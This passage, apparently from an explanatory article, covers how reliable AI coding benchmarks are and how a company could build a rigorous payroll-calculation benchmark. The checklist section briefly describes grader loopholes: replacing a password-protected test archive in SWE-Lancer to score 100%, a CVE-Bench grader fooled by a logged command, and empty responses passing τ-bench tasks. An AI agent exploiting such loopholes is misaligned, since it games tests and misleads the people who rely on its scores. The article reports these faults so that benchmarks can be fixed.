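A speedup also depends on the baseline. PyTorch has a setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent GPUs by rounding more coarsely, and KernelBench's baseline had it switched off. Zhang and colleagues switched it on and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch. On tasks that combine several operations, nearly all of the drop came from the baseline. The faster baseline is fair for users who can accept the coarser rounding, as is common in machine learning.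 Even 0.88 is favourable, because it uses the fastest correct kernel out of five for each task.

Choosing the fastest of several kernels can make timing noise look like a speedup. Suppose a model writes five kernels that are exactly as fast as PyTorch, and evaluators time them and PyTorch under the same conditions. Each of the six programs is equally likely to get the lowest time, so one of the model's kernels will appear to beat PyTorch five times out of six. Averaging more runs makes the apparent gain smaller but no less likely, so evaluators need to require a minimum gain or time the chosen kernel again.

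Ordinary Python benchmarks have similar problems. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-examined four efficiency benchmarks that give each task an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. They ran both solutions 30 times on each of 1,538 tasks. Only 94 of the supposedly faster solutions (6.11%) were significantly faster under the tests provided. If every pair were equally fast, a 5% significance threshold would still produce about 77 such results, but 92 of the 94 differences were large, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

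Le and colleagues then inspected 308 of the tasks that showed no significant gain. On 99 of them, the "fast" solution was not meaningfully better than the ordinary one, and in 15 of these cases the two were identical. On the other 209, the fast solution used a better algorithm or data structure, but the test inputs were too small to show the gain. One task asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three, while the fast one checks only pairs. The longest test list has six numbers, which make 20 groups of three. A list of 1,000 numbers would make 166 million groups of three but only about 500,000 pairs. When Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests, about a quarter of the 1,345 tasks they retested showed a significant gain.

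GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, generated the supposedly fast solution for 1,000 of the 1,538 tasks, so the 6.11% figure reflects weak reference solutions as well as weak tests.

A change that speeds up a program on one machine may not do so on another. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the reference solutions of three benchmarks based on whole codebases. They used four types of cloud machine and three rounds on each:

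| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference faster in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

Meeting a rule in all 12 replays is demanding, since a task that met it in 95% of replays, independently each time, would do so in all 12 only 54% of the time. A more basic problem with SWE-Perf is that its typical reference solution hardly changes the running time.

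Counting the instructions a processor executes gives more consistent results than timing the program. Kadam cites a measurement in which running time varied by 12% between runs and instruction counts by 0.03%. But an instruction count doesn't include time spent waiting for memory, and it doesn't fall when a program divides the same work among several processors.

### Formally verified programs

In formal verification, a programmer writes a specification, a precise logical statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the program satisfies it for every allowed input. A proof checker such as Lean then checks each step of the proof. If the harness also rejects unfinished proofs and added assumptions, a program can't pass by luck, as it can with tests.

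The specification can still be wrong. For HumanEval/58, the task about two lists' common elements, someone might specify that the result $r$ must be sorted, have no duplicates, and satisfy

$$x\in r\;\Rightarrow\;x\in l_1\text{ and }x\in l_2$$

for every $x$. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is easy. The formula requires everything in the result to be in both lists, but it doesn't require everything in both lists to be in the result. Replacing $\Rightarrow$ with $\Leftrightarrow$ fixes the error.

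Specifications can be too strict. If a specification requires a function to return only the elements two lists share, and also requires at least one element in the result, no program can satisfy it when the lists have nothing in common. Restrictions on the allowed inputs can also let incorrect programs pass. If a specification covers only lists that are both empty and non-empty, every program satisfies it because no such list exists.

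VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 tasks in Lean, grades code, specifications and proofs separately. It tests whether a model's specification accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones, though these tests can also miss faults. In the original experiments, the best model's specifications passed both checks on only about half of the tasks.

CLEVER, another 2025 benchmark, has 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval. The model must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. This rules out accidental agreement, but a correct specification fails if the model can't find the proof. Grading also depends on the hidden specification being right, and the proof checker can't verify that it matches what its author meant.

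## How to build a domain-specific benchmark that is informative

A general coding benchmark may not test the tax rules or clinical cut-offs that determine whether a specialised program is correct, so organisations that depend on such programs sometimes build their own benchmarks. For example, at a hypothetical payroll software company, a payroll specialist describes each change to a customer's pay rules and a programmer writes the calculation. The company wants to know whether an AI coding agent could write the calculation instead, so it plans a benchmark of 120 payroll-calculation tasks.

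### State the claim

The company begins with the claim it hopes to publish: "Given a pay rule as our specialists describe it, this agent's first program pays every employee the right amount X% of the time." To support that claim, the tasks have to come from real requests, the metric has to be pass@1, and a program has to fail if it pays even one of 500 employees the wrong amount.

Whether a benchmark counts test cases passed or tasks solved can change the result a great deal. *TEA-Bench-BR* (Estevam, 2026) tested agents on code for autism screening in Brazil. On the most complex screening tasks, programs by the larger of two Gemma 4 models passed 99.3% of the hidden test cases but solved 78.7% of the tasks.

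*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives three conditions for a passing score to support a claim about ability: the tasks match the intended work, the agent hasn't already seen the solutions, and the grader rejects wrong programs. A low score is informative only if the grader also accepts correct programs.

The sentence also limits what the company can conclude. A high score would not show that the agent writes readable code, or that it would notice when a customer asks for something illegal.

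### Sample from real work

If the specialists made up 120 tasks, they would probably choose interesting rules over common ones. Suppose the company's records contain 2,000 requests: 50% concern overtime, 30% deductions, 15% leave and 5% backdated corrections. A random sample of 120 would contain about 60 requests about overtime, 36 about deductions, 18 about leave and 6 about backdated corrections. If the agent solves 45, 18, 8 and 1 of these, respectively, it scores 72 out of 120, or 60%.

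Taking 30 tasks of each type would reveal more about the rare ones. But with the same success rates, the score would drop to about 47%, so the company would have to reweight the results before using them to predict performance on ordinary work.

Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) chose the balanced design for *DevBench*. They sampled 50,000 code completions from records of more than a billion, favouring suggestions that developers had rejected or heavily edited, and labelled 3,000 by hand. From these they derived six categories, such as using a software library correctly. The benchmark has 50 tasks for each category in each of six programming languages. The best model scored 43.5%. This score is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure the share of everyday completions that work.

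Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) chose ten categories for *CodeAssay*, based partly on a standard guide to software engineering, then wrote 185 Python tasks to fill them. This ensures variety, but the number of tasks in each category reflects the researchers' judgement rather than how often that kind of work comes up in practice.

Whichever method the company uses, it should record the requests it leaves out. If it drops every request whose right answer is disputed, the score applies only to clear requests.

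### Write complete specifications with experts

The rule "pay time and a half after 40 hours" lacks details that a programmer needs. An employee on £12.35 an hour who works seven hours of overtime gets £129.71 if the program rounds the overtime rate to the nearest penny first, and £129.68 if it rounds only the final amount. The rule also doesn't specify when the week starts or whether paid leave counts towards the 40 hours.

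Payroll specialists have to settle these points, because a programmer might choose a convention that is reasonable but wrong for payroll. Conventions that apply to every task can go on a shared page. Estevam used one to specify how to round, calculate a child's age in months and handle invalid answers. A psychologist and a speech therapist reviewed the benchmark's invented questionnaires and found three clinically wrong follow-up questions.

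The specification also has to name the functions and formats that the tests rely on. Pan and colleagues tested this on one project in RAL-Bench, their benchmark of whole applications. GPT-5.2 passed 17% of the functional tests when it wasn't given a description of the expected modules and 67% when it was, mainly because the tests could then find its code.

A benchmark needs a fixed copy of anything that changes over time, such as the tax tables for a stated year. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

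Pilot runs can expose rules missing from a benchmark's specification. After earlier runs, Estevam spelled out three rules that the larger Gemma model had missed and the hidden tests already checked. This made the specification fairer, but clarifying only the rules that one model misses also makes the benchmark easier where that model is weak, so it's better to look for gaps with human programmers first.

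### Test the tests

For each task, the payroll company asks two programmers to write solutions from the specification alone. If their programs calculate different pay for any employee, one programmer has made a mistake or the specification has two reasonable readings. A specialist decides which, and the company corrects the specification, the reference solution or the tests.

The company then plants mistakes that payroll programmers make, such as starting overtime at 41 hours instead of 40, rounding too early or using last year's tax table. Every wrong program should fail at least one hidden test. The company should also run each suite several times on the reference solution and remove tests whose results change, as *TestSuiteBench* does.

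In Siddeeq and colleagues' audit, an author who had not written the tasks tried to break each reference solution and its tests. Of the 138 tasks in the first batch, 28 had tests that required behaviour the description didn't state, and 59 had tests that accepted a wrong program the auditor had written. The team dropped three tasks and strengthened the tests for the other 135, which raised the number of assertions (individual checks) from 814 to 1,242.

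Siddeeq and colleagues then regraded 1,890 stored programs. Although 170 verdicts changed, the average score barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%, because 83 programs went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. But the gap between the best and worst models doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 points. Some of the original failures may be due to the method, since the models had written their programs from the corrected descriptions.

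Three of these benchmarks report how many planted errors their tests caught:

| Benchmark | Planted errors | Caught | How the researchers planted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA-Bench-BR | 1,955 | 100% | Hand-written rules for typical mistakes |
| RAL-Bench | 76 | 100% | Two defects in each of 38 applications |
| CodeAssay, hidden tests | 4,008 | 74.8% | An automatic tool |

The three studies used different kinds of error, so the 74.8% doesn't mean that CodeAssay has the weakest tests. Estevam aimed the planted errors and the test inputs at the same boundaries, and notes that a perfect result covers only the listed kinds of error. Pan and colleagues call their 76 defects a sanity check on representative failures, which may be easier to catch than a wrong rounding rule. Siddeeq and colleagues used errors that nobody had matched to the tests, and kept changes that don't alter a program's behaviour,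 so their figure is a lower bound.

The company should measure how many planted errors the scored tests catch on their own. CodeAssay's full test suites caught 82.6% of planted errors, but half of those tests are visible to the model and don't count towards its score, so the scored tests may catch fewer.

### Probe for contamination

A model may apply a famous rule from its training data instead of the version in the specification. Estevam tested for this with the PHQ-9, a public questionnaire for depression. One version of the task used the real scoring rules. A second used an invented name, a different question order and four altered cut-offs. The third, a trap, kept the real name and question order but used the altered cut-offs. If a program applied the original cut-offs in the trap, the model had probably taken them from its training data.

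The differences in the larger model's scores came from tests of whether the code rejected answers of the wrong data type. Without those tests, the model solved every task in all three versions. With them, it solved 47.2% of the real tasks, 16.7% of the ones with an invented name and 52.8% of the traps, where memory would have caused mistakes. The gap between the first two scores could be mistaken for an advantage from memory. Of the 48 errors that could have matched the original rules, none did. If those errors were independent, the true share that follow memory could still be as high as 6%.

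The payroll company can write its own tasks to check whether an agent follows the stated rule or relies on memory. One task could describe a "standard overtime rule" that starts at 38 hours instead of the usual 40, and include an employee who worked 39. A second version would give the same rule an invented name. An agent that gets the second version right and the first wrong is probably relying on the 40-hour rule it remembers. These extra tasks don't count towards the score.

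A trap shows whether a model follows its memory instead of the specification, but not whether the benchmark's own tasks have leaked. To prepare for a leak, the company can make the overtime threshold, pay rates and dates adjustable so that it can generate new versions of the tasks. *Specification-Driven Benchmarking for Automated Program Repair From Static Corpora to Executable Specifications* (2026) proposes that researchers share the generator instead of a fixed set of tasks. Each new set needs its own checks. When Estevam regenerated all 144 tasks, the new tests missed one of 1,969 planted errors, a calculation that treated every month as 30 days long.

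### Choose the number of tasks

The company should settle the final number before it pays for all 120 tasks, using a pilot of perhaps 20 to see how often agents disagree. By the usual formula, a score of 60% on 120 tasks has a 95% interval of about ±9 points. These are some results the company might get:

| Result on 120 tasks | What it shows |
|---|---|
| One agent solves 72 | Its true success rate is probably between 51% and 69% |
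| Two agents disagree on 24 tasks, and A wins 18 of them | A is probably better, since equally good agents would split this unevenly about 2% of the time |
| Two agents disagree on 24 tasks, and A wins 15 of them | Little, since equally good agents would split at least this unevenly about 31% of the time |
| One agent solves 1 of the 6 backdated corrections | Almost nothing, since its true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 64% |
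| One agent solves all 120 | It is very good, but an agent that fails 2.5% of the time would also get a perfect score in about 5% of evaluations |

A benchmark of 120 tasks is enough to tell an agent that solves 60% of tasks from one that solves 40%. It can also detect an 11-point lead about 80% of the time if the two agents' results differ on a fifth of the tasks. Detecting a 5-point lead as reliably would take about 620 tasks. 120 tasks can't establish that an agent is safe to use without review, because an agent with a perfect score could still make a mistake in one of every 40 rule changes.

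### Include baselines and a spread of difficulty

The simplest baseline is a program that does nothing. τ-bench includes airline requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts these tasks as solved if the database stays the same. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In the payroll benchmark, a program that leaves the old calculation unchanged should fail all 120 tasks, because any task it passes isn't testing the new rule.

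A human baseline shows how much of an agent's shortfall from a perfect score is due to the agent. If the company's programmers get only 85% of the rules right on their first try, an agent that gets 60% right is 25 points behind them. The programmers must not have helped to correct the tests, or they would have an unfair advantage. Skilled people are expensive, so new benchmarks often lack this baseline. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap in its benchmark.

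Tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails don't help to rank the agents. In CodeAssay, all 14 combinations of model and prompt solved the same 120 of the 185 tasks, so any difference in score had to come from the other 65. With the standard prompt, the benchmark separated 12 of 21 pairs of models. The two best models both scored 98.9%.

Benchmark designers can misjudge how difficult tasks will be. Estevam planned three levels of increasing complexity. The smaller Gemma model solved 38.0%, 22.2% and 0% of the tasks at these levels, but the larger one solved 77.8%, 85.2% and 78.7%. The larger model scored lowest on the supposedly easiest level, mostly because its code for one questionnaire accepted True as an answer where the rules required a number.

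The payroll company could remove the easy tasks to separate agents better, but its score would no longer reflect performance on ordinary work. The company can instead keep the random sample for the main score and report a harder set separately. It shouldn't fill the harder set with whatever the best agent fails, because that would also select tasks with unfair tests.

A benchmark should also measure how consistent a model is across repeated runs and how serious its errors are. At the third level, the larger Gemma model solved every task at least once in three attempts but only 47.2% of the tasks all three times. Estevam also counted dangerous mistakes. Across the three levels, the smaller model's programs missed 10.10% of the cases that called for a referral or indicated risk, and the larger model's missed 0.02%. In payroll, the equivalent would be how many employees were underpaid and by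 how much.

### Publish the audit with the score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should report what reviewers found and removed, which unstated details the tests depend on, how the authors checked for leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, it should include a separate score for them.

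For the payroll benchmark, the audit trail might look like this:

| Check | Published result |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 120 random requests out of 2,000, with 14 replaced because specialists couldn't agree on the right answer |
| Independent solutions | Programmers disagreed on 17 tasks, and the company corrected 12 specifications and 5 reference solutions |
| Planted errors | Tests caught 1,140 of 1,200; of the other 60, 41 turned out to be harmless and 19 led to new tests |
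| Familiar rules | No program followed the familiar rule in 10 trap tasks |
| Main score | 72 of 120 (60%, ±9 points) |
| Score on tasks that needed no correction | 64 of 103 (62%) |

The last two figures are close, so the corrected tasks don't account for the result. If the figures had been 60% and 75%, readers would have good reason to distrust one of them.

The results should also include a pass or fail for each task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that averages alone hide a benchmark's faults. Audits should include task-level results too. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without a verdict on every task, so outsiders can't remove the tasks it judged faulty and recalculate scores.

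Ganhotra would also apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't disclose what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them.

### What checklists catch

Several research groups have turned this kind of advice into checklists. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, is the most useful for testing agents. One part covers whether an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability being tested, another whether the grader recognises success, and a third how the benchmark's authors report results. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found task problems in seven, grading problems in seven and reporting problems in all ten.

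Some of the faults were severe. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could replace the files in a password-protected archive of tests without knowing the password, and score 100% without solving anything. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the grader accepted the command `SLEEP` in a database log as proof of one kind of attack, even if the database had never executed the command. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

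*Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility Matter* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader list for code benchmarks. Its 55 items run from design to release, and each has one of three priority levels for teams that can't do everything. It has less on how agents cheat and more on topics such as duplicate tasks, prompts and licences. BetterBench, an older list, has 46 criteria for AI benchmarks in general and also covers when to retire a benchmark.

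Cao and colleagues first reviewed 274 code benchmarks and have since expanded the review to 572. They found that 82.5% of benchmarks did not address contamination, 84.2% did not consider test coverage, and 64.0% of evaluations did not repeat their runs. The coverage figure makes test-based benchmarks look worse than they are, because only 210 of the 572 grade mainly with tests. But even if all of the about 81 benchmarks that reported coverage are among those 210, they make up only 39% of them.

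Lack of time and lack of awareness are both causes. In Cao and colleagues' survey of 49 researchers, all favoured having a checklist, but more than 40% thought it unimportant to record the hardware and software used in an experiment.

A checklist can show that a check was done, but not how well. A benchmark with two planted defects per application would satisfy an item on planted errors, and so would one with 33. Readers also need to see which errors were planted and which ones the tests missed.

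### Private tasks or outside checking

If the company publishes the payroll tasks, developers may train future models on them, but outsiders can't check the tasks if they stay private. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that keeping tasks private also doesn't stop developers from publishing only their best result.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes also hiding the tasks from the model's owner by running the model inside secure hardware, where neither side can see the other's material. The owner would have to hand over an encrypted copy of the model. The payroll company would probably have to rely instead on a contract that forbids storing its tasks or training on them.

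A common compromise is to publish some tasks and keep the others private. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, runs its private tests in-house and releases only overall scores. It excludes any model whose provider can't guarantee that it won't retain the data. This protects the tasks but prevents paired comparisons, which require task-by-task results.

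The payroll company could publish 30 tasks in full and, for the other 90, only a code number, a category and each agent's result. It could also pay an outside payroll specialist to inspect the private tasks and publish the number of faults found. A large gap between an agent's public and private scores might reveal a leak, but with 30 and 90 tasks, a gap of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance.

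### Expert time or more tasks

Experts' time usually limits the size of a specialised benchmark. Suppose a company is building a payroll benchmark, and each task takes ten hours of expert time, including two independent solutions and a review. The company would need 1,200 hours for 120 tasks. To halve the width of the confidence interval around a model's score, it would need 480 tasks, which would take 4,800 hours.

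Checking the existing tasks is often a better use of time than writing new ones. Doubling a benchmark from 120 to 240 tasks narrows the score's confidence interval from about ±9 to ±6 points. If the tests give the wrong verdict on 15% of tasks, the score can be off by up to 15 points, and adding more tasks of the same quality doesn't reduce that error.

Generating several tasks from one template is easy but adds little information. Suppose the company writes 30 pay rules and generates four versions of each with different numbers. An agent that understands a rule will usually get all four right. If the correlation between versions is 0.8, the 120 tasks carry about as much information as 35 independent ones, and the interval grows to ±16 points.

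All 36 tasks at the second level of TEA-Bench-BR are versions of a single questionnaire. The larger model scored 85.2% on them, with a published interval of 77.8% to 91.7%. That interval estimates how the model would do on more versions of the same questionnaire, not on other clinical forms.

Language models can write new tasks, but these might favour models from the same family. Kumarappan and colleagues tested for this by having GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each write 684 candidate tasks. They compared the results of nine newer models, adjusting for the model tested, the model that wrote the task, the programming language, the category and the length. The advantage on tasks from a model's own family was small and not statistically significant. The nine models also ranked almost the same whichever model wrote the tasks, with a correlation of at least 0.91. This is good evidence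 against a large bias, but rankings could agree this closely even if one family gained a point or two.

Two human reviewers still had to examine each generated task, without knowing which model had written it. The most common reason for rejection, in 32% of cases, was that the code was too simple or "textbook-perfect".

Agents can also help with the checking. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) use agents to look for hidden assumptions and fragile grading. They say human reviewers can't reliably catch these problems in tasks written by domain experts. In the payroll benchmark, agents could flag suspicious tasks for the specialists to judge.

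### When a general benchmark is enough

A new domain-specific benchmark may rank models the same way an existing leaderboard does. *BenchScope* (2026) estimated that six benchmarks on a Hugging Face leaderboard for language models together provided only about as much information as 1.7 independent scores. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

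Some domains depart from the general ranking. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that most academic subjects followed it closely, but a smaller group did not. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes a study in which benchmarks for particular occupations predicted scores on GDPval, a test of professional work, at least as well as general benchmarks did in most comparisons. That study had only ten models, so it's weak evidence about how large the benefit is.

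These correlations tend to be high when the models range from very weak to very strong, even if the best few would rank differently on payroll tasks. They can also be low just because a benchmark is small and noisy. The average correlation between DevBench's six categories was 0.44, but each category's score came from only 50 tasks, so part of the disagreement could be chance.

If the payroll company only wants to choose between two agents, and one is far ahead on every general coding benchmark, it probably doesn't need to spend the 1,200 hours. But even a general benchmark that ranked agents perfectly for payroll wouldn't show whether the best one gets 60% or 95% of pay rules right. The company needs that number to decide how much of the agent's code its programmers have to check.
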